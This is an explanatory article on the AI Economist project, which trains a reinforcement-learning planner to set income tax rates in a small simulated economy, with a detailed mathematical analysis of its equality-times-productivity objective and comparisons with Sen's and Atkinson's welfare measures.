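# Tax policies trained by reinforcement learning to maximise equality times productivity

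## Income tax, redistribution and the simulated economy

The AI Economist is a research project in which a computer program sets income tax rates for a small simulated economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues at Harvard University and the business-software company Salesforce introduced it in *The AI Economist* in April 2020. The simulated workers, or agents, gather materials, trade them, build houses for coins and pay tax on what they earn. The program that sets the rates, called the planner, is trained to maximise an index of equality among the agents multiplied by the total coins they hold. Both the planner and the agents learn by trial and error, without built-in knowledge of economics.

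### Why redistribution can shrink the total

Suppose a government taxes incomes and pays all the revenue back in equal shares. This moves money from high earners to low earners, so incomes become more equal. Total income would stay the same if everyone kept working as much as before, but the tax lowers the reward for work. Someone who was only just willing to take an extra job at full pay may turn it down when a third of the pay goes in tax, and then the job produces neither income for the worker nor revenue to share. The equal share also discourages work, because people who already have more money have less need to earn extra. Total income falls most when the most productive people cut back.

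At one extreme, a government could leave incomes untaxed, and at the other it could pool all incomes and divide them equally. Zheng and colleagues tried full pooling in their simulation and got almost perfect equality but very low output. Optimal tax theory is the branch of economics that looks for the best policy between these extremes. A tax on ability would not discourage work, since nobody could lower their bill by working less, but governments observe incomes, not abilities. The economist James Mirrlees built the modern theory around this limitation. The planner has the same limitation, because it has data on what agents own and earn but not on how skilled they are. In 2001 Emmanuel Saez used Mirrlees's approach to derive a formula for tax rates, which is the main benchmark for the planner.

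Economists define the "best" policy with a social welfare function, a rule that turns the situations of all members of a society into one number to be maximised. The plain utilitarian rule adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weights, while a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls counts only the poorest. Inverse-income-weighted welfare lies between the two, adding up everyone's wellbeing but weighting each person by one divided by their income. The equality index times total coins is also a social welfare function, but an unusual one because it includes only coins and not the effort of earning them. In 2020 the researchers used "utilitarian" for equal weights, but in the journal version, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) used it for the inverse-income-weighted sum.

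### Brackets, marginal rates and one tax bill

Most income taxes divide income into brackets and apply a separate rate to the income within each one. The marginal rate is the share of the next coin earned that goes to tax. This rate affects the decision to do a little more work, rather than the average rate, which is the total tax divided by total income.

The simulated economy has seven brackets. The researchers copied the cut-offs from the US federal schedule for single taxpayers, with one coin standing for 1,000 dollars, so that the brackets begin at 0, 9.7, 39.475, 84.2, 160.725, 204.1 and 510.3 coins. The US rates that they used for comparison are 10, 12, 22, 24, 32, 35 and 37 per cent. An agent that earns 100 coins in a year under those rates owes the following:

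| Part of the income (coins) | Rate | Tax (coins) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9.7 | 10% | 0.97 |
| 9.7 to 39.475 | 12% | 3.57 |
| 39.475 to 84.2 | 22% | 9.84 |
| 84.2 to 100 | 24% | 3.79 |
| Whole income | | 18.17 |

The agent's marginal rate is 24 per cent and its average rate is about 18 per cent. If three other agents earn 20 coins each, they each owe 2.21 coins. The four tax bills total 24.79 coins, and every agent receives a quarter of that, or 6.20 coins. The high earner ends the year with 88.02 coins and the others with 23.99 each. The total is still 160 because no revenue leaves the economy, so the researchers can measure productivity by the coins all agents hold, either before or after tax.

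Because the simulation shares tax revenue equally, an agent in a group of four gets back a quarter of its own tax, so a marginal rate of 24 per cent takes a net 18 per cent of its next coin. In a group of ten the figure is 21.6 per cent, and in a country of millions the refund is negligible. High rates therefore discourage work somewhat less in the simulation than they would in a large population of otherwise identical workers.

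### Reinforcement learning

The project uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a numerical reward. At each step the program receives data about part of the simulated world, called an observation, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the observation. Here the policy is a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes the observation as input and gives a probability for every available action. Training runs the simulation repeatedly and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. Each complete run is called an episode.

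Rewards often arrive late, since an agent may walk for many steps before it has anything to sell. The programs therefore maximise the sum of all future rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.998 per step, so a reward 500 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. An agent's reward at each step is the change in its own wellbeing, and the planner's is the change in social welfare. Because they all learn at the same time, the planner's changes to the tax rates keep altering which behaviour is rewarded, and the agents' responses keep altering which rates raise social welfare.

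### The rules of Gather-Trade-Build

The simulated economy, called Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of 25 by 25 cells for four agents and 40 by 40 for ten. Water blocks movement. Some cells produce wood and others stone. An agent collects a unit by stepping onto a cell that holds one. The emptied cell then has a 1 per cent chance per step of producing another, so materials are scarce. An agent observes only the 11-by-11 block of cells around it, its own stocks and skills, the market and the current tax rates.

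An agent builds a house from one unit of wood and one of stone. The house stays on the map, where it can block other agents' paths. The builder receives between 10 and 30 coins for it, depending on its building skill, which differs between agents and stays fixed during an episode. These coins come from outside the simulation, as if the rest of the world were buying the houses. Trading only moves coins between agents, so building is the only source of new money. In the four-agent economy of 2020, the payments were 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house, so a house built by the most skilled agent added about twice as much money as one built by the least skilled.

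Agents buy and sell wood and stone in a market that works much like a commodity exchange. A buyer posts a bid for one unit at a whole-number price from 0 to 10 coins, and a seller posts an asking price in the same range. Each order stays open for up to 50 steps, and an agent may have at most five open orders for each material. When a bid meets or exceeds an asking price, the trade takes place at the price of whichever order came first. If two sellers are asking 3 and 7 coins for a stone and a buyer then bids 8, the buyer pays 3.

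Each activity requires the same amount of labour from every agent: 0.21 for moving or gathering a unit of a resource, 0.05 for a trade, 2.1 for building a house and 0 for standing still.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, split into ten tax years of 100. On the first step of each year, the planner sets the rate for each of the seven brackets to a multiple of 5% from 0% to 100%, or leaves it unchanged. That makes about 1.8 billion possible schedules. The bracket cut-offs are fixed, and one schedule applies to every agent. At the end of the year, the simulation collects each agent's tax and divides the revenue equally among the agents. Taxable income is the change in an agent's coins since the year began, so a builder in effect deducts what it spent on wood and stone.

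### The agents' utility

Each agent tries to maximise its utility, the economist's term for a numerical measure of wellbeing:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the number of coins the agent holds after all taxes and equal shares so far. L is its total labour since the start of the episode, counted at the costs above and subtracted one for one. The exponent η (eta) sets how fast extra coins lose value as an agent grows richer. At η = 0 every coin would be worth the same. The researchers used 0.23, which makes the first term concave, so it rises with C but ever more slowly. The next coin adds about C^(−0.23) to utility, or 0.59 for an agent with 10 coins, 0.35 for one with 100 and 0.20 for one with 1,000.

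These numbers show how a tax can reduce output. Suppose the most skilled agent in the 2020 simulation holds 1,000 coins, and wood and stone cost 4 coins each. A house brings in 22.2 coins and leaves 14.2 after materials, worth about 2.9 units of utility. The work, one build and two trades, reduces utility by 2.2 units, so the agent gains by building. If tax takes a net 30 per cent of the 14.2 coins, their value drops to about 2.0 units and the agent is better off not building. The economy then loses 22.2 coins, and the agents who would have sold the materials lose a sale.

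### How agents become gatherers or builders

Trained agents settle into occupations, although no rule in the simulation assigns them. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues described a typical episode without taxes. The two least skilled agents never built houses and lived by selling what they collected, which was wood for one and stone for the other. The most skilled agent did little except buy materials and build. The second most skilled agent built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling.

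An outside programmer's run of the released code, published as *aie train* and also without taxes, shows the same pattern in detail. One agent, which earned 22.25 coins per house, built 108 houses and bought 104 units of wood and 96 of stone at about 4 coins each. Another, which earned 16.47 coins per house, built 15 and also sold materials. The other two only sold materials. The economy produced about 2,690 coins, and the main builder finished with roughly 1,600 of them. This is a single run by a hobbyist and proves little by itself, but the prices help explain the pattern. A house uses materials that would sell for about 8 coins, so an agent earning 11.3 coins per house gains only 3.3 by building, for about 2 units of labour. It could instead collect another unit of wood and sell it for 4 coins, which takes about 1.3 units of labour even when the wood is five steps away. For an agent earning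 22.2 coins per house, the same comparison strongly favours building.

The result is a little more surprising because all agents share one neural network. They behave differently only because their observations, which include their own skill, differ.

Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the division of labour came entirely from differences in skill, but their set-up suggests that starting location also contributed. In the article's main map, each agent's starting place depends on its skill: the least skilled quarter begins among the wood, the next among the stone, the third where there is both, and the most skilled in a region with no materials. A builder that starts with nothing to gather has an obvious reason to buy materials. The 2020 experiments are better evidence on this point, because the researchers assigned skills and starting places at random and specialisation still appeared,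 although the researchers also named location as one of its sources. The agents in those experiments found their occupations by themselves, but the researchers had tuned the labour costs and skills by hand, partly so that agents would have to be strategic about how they earned a living and partly so that incomes would fall into the tax brackets roughly as American incomes did in 2018.

### Three versions of the work

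The first preprint, of 28 April 2020, called the game Gather-and-Build and used four agents on one map. On 5 August 2021 the group posted a second preprint, *The AI Economist* (2021), which kept the labour costs, the utility exponent and the price limit but added economies of ten agents and several new maps. *Science Advances* published the peer-reviewed article on 4 May 2022. All three have the same main title, and people often cite results from one as if they came from another.

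| | Zheng and colleagues, 2020 | Zheng and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 4 and 10 |
| Maps | One, in four quadrants | Four quadrants, plus a world in two halves |
| Starting places | Random | Set by skill or by scenario |
| Planner's objective | Equality index times productivity | The same product or, in separate runs, inverse-income-weighted welfare |
| Planner observes the map | Yes | No |
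| Training with taxes | 400 million steps | 1 billion steps |
| Check against tax theory | None | A one-step economy of 100 agents |
| Human players | Yes | No |

Impassable water divides Split-World into an upper half with wood and stone and a lower half with only stone, so agents in the lower half can get wood only by buying it. The researchers ran four variants with ten agents, which differ in who starts in the upper half. In one variant it is the three most skilled agents, and in another the three least skilled. These four variants and the two sizes of the four-quadrant map make six scenarios. In the one-step economy, each agent chooses only how much to work, and nobody trades. Saez's formula applies there almost exactly as he derived it, so the researchers could compare the planner's rates with a known answer.

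Salesforce presented the move from four agents to ten as a sign that the method could work in larger economies. Ten agents are still very few for an income distribution, and in the four-agent economy the top of the distribution is a single agent.

Salesforce had released the simulation code by late August 2020, according to Synced's *Salesforce's AI-Powered Economist Seeks to Optimize Income Equality and Productivity* (2020). The release, *Foundation + AI Economist*, is a modular toolkit that other researchers can use to build their own simulated economies. Salesforce archived the code on 6 November 2023, and it has been read-only since.

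## How equality times productivity is defined and why it was chosen

The researchers defined both factors of the planner's objective, equality and productivity, in 2020 and kept the definitions in the two later versions.

### The equality index

The equality index starts from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that compares each person's money with everyone else's. For N agents, where xᵢ is the number of coins that agent i holds, the formula is:

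Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ xᵢ)

The numerator is the sum of the gaps in coins between all pairs of agents, with each gap counted twice. If everyone holds the same amount, every gap is zero and so is the index. Because the sum is divided by the total coins, doubling everyone's coins leaves the index unchanged.

Suppose four agents hold 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins. The gaps between the six pairs of agents are 10, 20, 130, 10, 120 and 110 coins, which add up to 400, or 800 when each counts twice. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 200 = 1,600, so the Gini index is 800 / 1,600 = 0.5.

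In a small group the Gini index cannot reach 1. If one agent out of four owns everything, it is 0.75, and with ten agents the maximum is 0.9. The researchers correct for this so that equality runs from 0 to 1 in a group of any size:

Equality = 1 − Gini × N / (N − 1)

For the four agents, equality is 1 − 0.5 × 4/3, or 1/3. Without the 4/3 correction it would be 1/2. The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* presents its results with equality described simply as one minus the Gini index, which is a good approximation only for large groups.

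The formula uses the coins each agent has accumulated since the start of the episode, after paying taxes and receiving equal shares of the revenue. Agents start with nothing and never spend coins on consumption, so by the end the index measures inequality in total income over ten years. If one of two agents earns 100 coins in each odd year and the other earns 100 in each even year, income is as unequal as possible every year, but their equality after ten years is 1. Salesforce compared an episode to a working career, which would make the index closer to a measure of lifetime income inequality than to the yearly Gini figures that governments publish.

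### Productivity and the product

Productivity is the sum of the agents' coins, which is 200 in the example. Economists usually use the word to mean output per worker or per hour, but here it means a total, which the researchers compare to GDP. Equality times productivity is 1/3 × 200, or 66.7 coins. Four agents with 16.7 coins each would have the same score.

Redistribution can raise this score a great deal. Suppose a tax takes 30 per cent of each agent's income and returns the revenue to the four agents in equal shares. If nobody works less, they end up with 22, 29, 36 and 113 coins. The total is still 200, but equality rises from 0.33 to 0.53 and the product from 66.7 to 106.7. If the tax did discourage work, and everyone's income fell by the same proportion, the total would have to drop by 37.5 per cent, to 125 coins, before the product was back at 66.7.

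### What the researchers said about the choice

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* calls the product its primary social welfare function and describes it as a trade-off between equality and productivity. It notes that many other choices are possible, and does not derive the product from any principle or cite an earlier use of it. The 2021 version describes the product only briefly, as a balance between the two goals. The peer-reviewed version repeats that description and lists the freedom to choose any policy objective among the method's advantages.

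The researchers explain more fully why they care about equality. They cite work that links large income gaps to lost economic opportunity and worse health. In ZDNet's *Salesforce's AI Economist research wants to explore the equilibrium*, Zheng cited growing inequality and the difficulty of designing taxes that help both equality and productivity as reasons for taking up the subject. In a first-person account for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the developers described success as an optimal balance between the two. These are reasons not to maximise total income alone, but they would support adding the two measures just as well as multiplying them.

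Neither the three papers nor Salesforce's two posts about them explain why the researchers multiplied equality by productivity. The later post calls the product "a combined measure" and stresses that people, not the AI system, set the goal.

This brevity is understandable in a paper about a training method, because the example objective needs little defence if the method works with any objective. But the headline results depend on which objective was chosen. Salesforce announced in 2020 that its planner had improved "the trade-off between equality and productivity" by 16 per cent, a figure that refers to equality multiplied by productivity. Combining the two measures differently would have given a different percentage, and might have ranked a different tax policy first.

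### Multiplying compared with adding

The reasons that follow are reconstructions from the arithmetic, and the researchers may have had others in mind. They needed some way to combine the two measures, because reinforcement learning requires a single reward. The obvious alternative to a product is a weighted sum:

Score = total coins + λ × equality

Here λ (lambda) is the number of coins that a rise in equality from 0 to 1 is worth. The table compares the two methods for three invented tax policies. The last column squares equality and is used in the discussion of exponents below.

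| Policy | Equality | Total coins | Product | Sum, λ = 100 | Sum, λ = 300 | Equality² × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light taxes | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 220 | 260 | 8 |
| Moderate taxes | 0.5 | 110 | 55 | 160 | 260 | 27.5 |
| Heavy taxes | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 140 | 320 | 40.5 |

**Conversion rate.** Adding equality and productivity requires choosing a weight, λ. Light taxes have the highest sum when λ is below about 214, and heavy taxes when it is above that. Multiplying them requires no weight, but it still involves a judgement about how many coins a gain in equality is worth, and that rate changes with the state of the economy. A rise of 0.01 in equality makes up for a loss of roughly 10 coins under light taxes, about 2 coins under moderate taxes and about half a coin under heavy taxes.

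Changing the unit of money does not change how the product ranks the three tax levels. In dollars, at 1,000 to the coin, the products are 40,000, 55,000 and 45,000, so moderate taxes still come first. The sum's ranking can change. With λ at 300, heavy taxes come first in coins, but light taxes come first in dollars, with 200,060, because the totals are then far larger than the equality term. Multiplying λ by 1,000 as well would correct this, so it is a practical nuisance and not a fundamental flaw. Still, the product is convenient for a project that compares economies of four and ten agents, because a fixed λ would carry a different relative weight in each.

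The same property is also open to objection, because a real tenfold rise in income affects the product in the same way as a change of currency. Maximising the product therefore means giving up the same percentage of income for a given rise in equality, whether the economy is poor or rich. One could reasonably argue that a rich society can afford to give up a larger percentage.

With a product, a 1 per cent gain in one factor offsets a loss of roughly 1 per cent in the other. If equality under moderate taxes rises from 0.500 to 0.505, the total can fall by 0.99 per cent, from 110 to 108.9 coins, and the product stays at 55. This holds from any starting point, which makes results easy to read. The 2020 planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with an untaxed economy, so its product was about 31 per cent higher. With a sum, the rate depends on the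 starting point. When λ is 300, a 1 per cent rise in equality offsets a 0.3 per cent fall in the total under light taxes and a 5.4 per cent fall under heavy taxes.

The rule is less exact for large changes, since a 50 per cent gain in one factor offsets a loss of only a third in the other. Percentage changes in equality can also mislead because they depend on the starting value. If the total number of coins stays constant, raising equality from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 12.5 per cent, even though both changes narrow the gaps between agents by the same number of coins.

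If one agent owns all 330 coins in an economy, equality is 0 and so is the product, but the sum with λ at 300 is 330, higher than for any policy in the table. If four agents share 25 coins equally, the sum is 325 but the product is only 25. The product's low value in the second case is useful when a program sets the taxes, because setting every rate to 100 per cent comes close to that case, as full pooling did in 2020. Equality is undefined when nobody owns a coin, because the Gini formula then divides by zero, but the product approaches zero as the total does.

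**Intermediate policies.** No value of λ gives moderate taxes the highest weighted sum, because they score higher than light taxes only if λ is above 300 and higher than heavy taxes only if λ is below 150. Moderate taxes are still on the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no alternative improves on in both equality and total coins. On a graph of total coins against equality, they lie below the straight line that joins light and heavy taxes, so the frontier has a dent there (it is non-convex). Policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and sliding that line outwards to find the highest sum always leads to a point outside the dent. Policies with the same product lie on a curve that bends inwards, so a point inside the dent can have the highest product.

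A product cannot pick out every such point. If moderate taxes left 85 coins instead of 110, their product would be 42.5 and heavy taxes would score higher. It is also unclear how much this advantage matters in Gather-Trade-Build. The frontier that the researchers drew in 2020 was only an illustration, so it is not evidence that the simulated economy's frontier has a dent.

### Why equal exponents are a value judgement

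The plain product shares most of these advantages with other formulas. For example, if the equality index is squared before it is multiplied by the total, the result still needs no λ, ranks policies the same way in coins and in dollars, falls to zero when either factor does, and can pick out points in a dent. But a 1 per cent gain in equality then offsets a loss of about 2 per cent in the total, instead of about 1 per cent.

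That changes which tax level in the table scores highest. The plain product is highest for moderate taxes, but squaring equality makes it highest for heavy taxes. Taking the square root of equality gives scores of about 89, 78 and 47, making light taxes the highest. Moderate taxes score highest only if the exponent on equality is between about 0.65 and 1.34.

The exponent therefore plays the same role as λ in a weighted sum. Leaving it at 1 means treating a 1 per cent gain in equality as worth a 1 per cent loss of income, a value judgement that is easy to miss because an exponent of 1 does not appear in the formula. The researchers offer no evidence that people share this judgement. The strongest argument for equal exponents is that they are a simple default, whereas a researcher who tuned the exponent could steer the result. A fairer test would report which policy scores best at each of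 a range of exponents.

Even the correction for group size affects the balance between equality and productivity. Without it, equality would be one minus the Gini index, and in a four-agent economy the three policies in the table would score 80, 68.8 and 46.3, with light taxes first. The correction lowers the equality index most where holdings are least equal, so it gives inequality more weight. With ten agents the effect is weaker, and moderate taxes come first with or without the correction.

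### The other objective: inverse-income-weighted welfare

The papers' other objective is a weighted average of the agents' utilities:

Welfare = Σᵢ ωᵢ uᵢ, where ωᵢ = (1/xᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/xⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the agent's utility, and the weight ωᵢ (omega) is one divided by its coins, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. For the four agents from the first example, the calculation is as follows, before subtracting labour:

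| Coins held | Weight | Utility from coins | Weight × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5250 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.2625 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 0.1750 | 16.5 | 2.9 |
| 140 | 0.0375 | 57.0 | 2.1 |
| All agents | 1 | | 11.4 |

The poorest agent has 14 times the weight of the richest. The same weights apply to labour, so one more unit of work by the poorest agent lowers welfare by 0.525, while one more unit by the richest lowers it by less than 0.04. The later Salesforce post describes this objective as "the sum of all individual agent utility", which is misleading because it leaves out the weights. In a plain sum, the richest agent would account for 62 per cent of the utility from coins, compared with 19 per cent in the weighted sum.

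The researchers are not fully consistent about the weights either. In the main text of the 2022 version of *The AI Economist*, they say the weights depend on income before tax, but the formula in the methods section uses the coins that agents hold after taxes and equal shares. In 2020 they used the measure only to evaluate policies, and they calculated it with after-tax holdings.

Equality times productivity can be calculated from the number of coins each agent owns. Weighted welfare also requires each agent's labour and a formula for how agents value money and effort. The simulation supplies both, but the planner cannot observe labour or utility, and a real tax authority would have the same difficulty. The researchers may also have chosen the product for this reason, given how much they emphasised learning from observable data, though they do not say so.

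Weighted welfare also depends on the unit of money. If the simulation counted dollars instead of coins, the value of a given holding would grow by a factor of about 200 while the labour costs stayed the same. Those costs would then hardly affect the score unless the researchers rescaled them too.

In the 2022 experiments, the choice of objective changed how existing tax rules ranked. The Saez tax always did better than the US rates on weighted welfare, but the US rates often did better on the product, especially with ten agents. In the ten-agent version of the four-quadrant map, the planner also set lower rates overall when it maximised the product than when it maximised weighted welfare.

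Both measures can fail to rise when the richest agent gains coins and nobody else loses any. Suppose the richest of the four agents gains another 60 coins without extra work, raising the economy's total from 200 to 260. The product stays at 66.7. In weighted welfare, that agent's utility rises but its weight falls. If all four agents have done the same amount of labour, weighted welfare drops slightly, from 11.45 to 11.42 before subtracting that labour.

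## What the product rewards and what it ignores

The richest agent's gains, however large, do not change the product, because the product is a weighted sum of the agents' coins in which the richest agent has a weight of zero. This is true for any number of agents.

### The weights behind the formula

Let S be the total number of coins and D the sum of the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair once. The Gini index is then D / (N × S), and the equality index is 1 − D / ((N − 1) × S). Multiplying the equality index by S gives:

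Product = S − D / (N − 1)

For the four agents with 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, S is 200 and D is 400, so the product is 200 − 400/3, or 66.7.

Now number the agents from 1, the poorest, to N, the richest. An extra coin for agent i adds one to S. It also widens the gaps to the i − 1 agents below it by one coin each and narrows the gaps to the N − i agents above it. D therefore changes by (i − 1) − (N − i), and the product changes by 2(N − i) / (N − 1). Adding this up over every agent's coins gives the identity:

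Product = 2/(N − 1) × Σᵢ (N − i) xᵢ

The factor 2(N − i) / (N − 1) is the agent's rank weight. The table compares these weights with the ones that would apply if equality were one minus the Gini index.

| Agent | Coins | Weight in the product | Weight × coins | Weight with 1 − Gini | Weight × coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 2 | 20 | 7/4 | 17.5 |
| Second poorest | 20 | 4/3 | 26.7 | 5/4 | 25 |
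| Second richest | 30 | 2/3 | 20 | 3/4 | 22.5 |
| Richest | 140 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 35 |
| All agents | 200 | | 66.7 | | 100 |

With the plain Gini index, the richest agent's coins have a small weight, but it has so many that it contributes more to the score than any other agent. Its contribution drops to zero only because of the N/(N − 1) correction for group size.

This is easier to see by comparing agents in pairs. Farris (2010), in *The Gini Index and Measures of Inequality*, interprets the Gini index by comparing the lower of two randomly chosen incomes with the average income. In the group of four, the lower holdings in the six possible pairs of different agents are 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30 coins. Their average is 16.7, and the product is four times that average. The richest agent never has the lower holding. The plain Gini index also allows the same agent to be picked twice, which raises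 the average to 25 coins, and the richest agent's 140 coins count only when that agent is picked twice. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls this second average the Sen mean, after the economist Amartya Sen.

With two agents, the product is twice the number of coins the poorer one holds. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* illustrates its training method with an imaginary two-agent economy, where maximising the product would mean following Rawls's rule, applied to coins instead of wellbeing. With ten agents, the weights fall from 2 for the poorest agent to 0 for the richest, in steps of 2/9. In a population of millions, a person's weight is about twice the share of people who are richer, so the top tenth have an average weight of 0.1 and the bottom tenth 1.9. The correction for small populations hardly matters at that size, and only the richest person has a weight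 of exactly zero. In the four-agent economy, however, the richest agent is a quarter of the population and has zero weight, even though that agent may own most of the coins.

### Coins earned, taxed and destroyed

Neither gains nor losses by the richest agent change the score, as long as no other agent has more. Suppose four agents have 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, and the richest loses 110. The economy has lost more than half its money, but the score is unchanged. Likewise, four agents with one coin each have a score of 4, as do three agents with one coin each and a fourth with 1,000.

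Redistribution changes the score by an amount that depends on who pays the tax. The weights add up to N, so sharing one coin equally among all agents adds 1 to the score. If the coin comes from the richest agent, the score rises by 1, because that agent's coins have a weight of 0. If it comes from the poorest, whose coins have a weight of 2, the score falls by 1. For the two agents in the middle, the score falls by 1/3 if the second poorest pays and rises by 1/3 if the second richest does. The 30 per cent tax from the previous section takes 3, 6, 9 and 42 coins from the four agents, poorest first, which changes the score by −3, −2, +3 and +42. These changes add up to 40, which matches the rise from 66.7 to 106.7 in that section.

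These figures hold only while no agent changes rank. When all agents own the same amount, giving one of them another coin leaves the product unchanged, because that agent becomes the richest, but taking a coin from one of them lowers the product by 2. Because rank depends on accumulated coins, an agent that earns more than anyone else in one tax year can still have a high weight if it earned little before.

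Under these weights, a house that earns less can add more to the score. Suppose the agents in the 2020 economy rank by wealth in the same order as by skill. A house built by the least skilled agent brings in 11.3 coins and adds 22.6 to the score. A house built by the most skilled agent brings in 22.2 coins, which add nothing while that agent keeps them. If it pays the poorest agent 4 coins for wood and the second poorest 4 coins for stone, the score rises by 13.3. At a marginal rate of 30 per cent, tax on the remaining 14.2 coins adds another 4.3 once the simulation has shared it out. The planner therefore has good reason to keep the richest agent working, but only because some of the coins reach the others.

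### Sen's welfare function

Economists have used nearly the same formula since the 1970s. Sen measured social welfare as average income multiplied by one minus the Gini index. *A Social-Psychological Reconstruction of Amartya Sen’s Measures of Inequality and Social Welfare* (Stark and Budzinski, 2021) traces this form to Sen's *Real National Income* (1976), but it seems to be slightly older. *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity* (Amiel and Cowell, 1997) lists a 1972 formula by Sheshinski that differs only by a factor for population size. Using average instead of total income makes no difference when the population is fixed, so the planner's objective differs from Sen's function only in the N/(N − 1) correction.

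Lecture notes by Neri, in *Social Economics and Public Policy*, derive Sen's function by weighting each income by the share of people who have more. Three assumptions determine the formula except for the richest person's weight: a person's weight depends only on rank, it falls by the same step from each rank to the next, and an equal distribution scores its average income. Setting the richest person's weight at half a step gives Sen's function, and setting it at zero gives the planner's. The equal steps are the hardest assumption to defend, since someone who favours the poor could just as well want the weights to fall quickly at first and slowly later.

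Stark and Budzinski complain that Sen never justified basing his function on the Gini index rather than another measure of inequality. Sen later defended the function as an "intuitive and usable welfare indicator", which they find unpersuasive. They instead develop a suggestion from his 1973 book that in any pair of people, the one with less suffers "some depression on finding his income to be lower", in proportion to the gap. Adding up this distress over all pairs leads to the Gini index. Stark and Budzinski define each person's relative deprivation as the sum of the income gaps to everyone richer, divided by the size of the population. Sen's function is then average income minus average deprivation.

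The planner's objective fits this account if the sum of each agent's shortfalls is divided by the number of *other* agents. In the example, the agent with 10 coins trails the other three by 10, 20 and 130, which gives a deprivation of 53.3. The agents with 20 and 30 coins have deprivations of 43.3 and 36.7, and the richest has none. Subtracting these from the total income of 200 gives a score of 66.7. Giving the richest agent another coin raises total income by one and the deprivation of each of the other three agents by a third, so the score does not change.

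The agents in Gather-Trade-Build are no worse off when a neighbour gets richer. A designer could still choose to maximise equality times productivity because they believe real people mind inequality, but the formula would then reflect the designer's view rather than the simulated workers' preferences.

### Gains that make nobody poorer

A welfare function is monotonic if it rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Stark and Budzinski prove that Sen's function is monotonic, even though a gain near the top increases the Gini index. In a population of n, one more unit of income for the k-th poorest person raises the function by (2(n − k) + 1) / n². With four people, this is 7/16 for the poorest and 1/16 for the richest. They call the result surprising and expect it to matter for the design of taxes, because Sen's function rises with any growth in incomes, however unevenly the gains are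 shared.

The planner's product narrowly lacks the property. It never falls when someone's income rises, but it stays the same when that person is the richest. Amiel and Cowell show how differently indices can respond with an example of three people whose incomes are 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500, and the highest then rises to 4,600. The table adds the planner's product to their two indices, divided by three to make it comparable.

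| Index | Highest income 4,500 | Highest income 4,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Average × (1 − Gini), Sen's function | 3,778 | 3,789 |
| Planner's product, per person | 3,667 | 3,667 |
| Average × (1 − Gini) / (1 + Gini) | 3,579 | 3,572 |

The index in the last row, which Amiel and Cowell attribute to Chipman and Dagum, falls even though nobody has lost anything. For large populations, their test for monotonicity is that a 1 per cent rise in average income must make up for a loss of more than 1 per cent of equality. The planner's product is exactly on the borderline because it weights percentage changes in the two equally.

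This bears on the choice of exponents in the previous section. If the equality index has an exponent a before it is multiplied by the total, the score can be rewritten as:

Equalityᵃ × S = Productᵃ × S^(1−a)

A gain by the richest agent changes S but not the product, so it raises the score if a is below 1 and lowers it if a is above 1. When the richest agent's holding rises from 140 to 240 coins, the score falls from 22.2 to 14.8 if equality is squared (a = 2) and rises from 115 to 141 if its square root is used (a = 0.5). An exponent of 1 is the highest at which a gain never lowers the score. This is a better argument for equal exponents than simplicity, but the researchers did not make it, and it sets only an upper limit. Someone who thinks every gain should raise the score would choose an exponent below 1.

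Amiel and Cowell point out that monotonicity lacks universal support as a welfare principle. A person who thinks that great fortunes harm a society may be content with a score that does not rise with them. But the product does not reflect that view either, since it never falls when the richest agent gains.

### Other rank weights and Atkinson's alternative

Sen's function belongs to a larger family, the generalised Ginis, which Weymark (1981) studied in *Generalized gini inequality indices*. Weights in this family still depend on rank and decline from poorest to richest, but the steps need not be equal. *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality* (Donaldson and Weymark, 1980) reduced the choice of weights to one number. When that number is whole, the welfare score is the lowest income found, on average, among that many people drawn at random, with repeats allowed.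 In the example, one draw gives the ordinary average of 50 coins, two give Sen's 25 and three give 17.2. With more draws, the score approaches the poorest agent's 10 coins.

The planner's product follows the same principle, with two draws and no repeats. Drawing three of the four agents instead would give the two richest no weight. The researchers could have raised or lowered the weight on the poorest agents by changing the number of draws, and the objective would still have depended only on coins.

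Anthony Atkinson took a different approach. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, objected that conventional measures such as the Gini index rest on hidden assumptions about social welfare. His own index has an explicit parameter for aversion to inequality, and when he applied it to international data, the ranking of countries depended heavily on the value chosen. It uses the equally distributed equivalent income: the amount that, if everyone received it, would give the same welfare as the actual distribution. It can be written as:

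Equivalent income = (average of xᵢᵃ)^(1/a), for a below 1

The parameter a is Atkinson's, not the exponent on equality, and lower values give more weight to the poor. At a = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean. The next table gives the equivalent holding under each approach for five distributions of coins among four agents. For the planner's product, this is the score divided by four.

| Coins held | Planner's product | Sen's function | Atkinson, a = 0.5 | Atkinson, a = −1 |
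|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 140 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 38.9 | 21.0 |
| 10, 20, 30, 240 | 16.7 | 31.3 | 51.1 | 21.3 |
| 10, 20, 30, 30 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 21.6 | 18.5 |
| 0, 50, 50, 50 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 0 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

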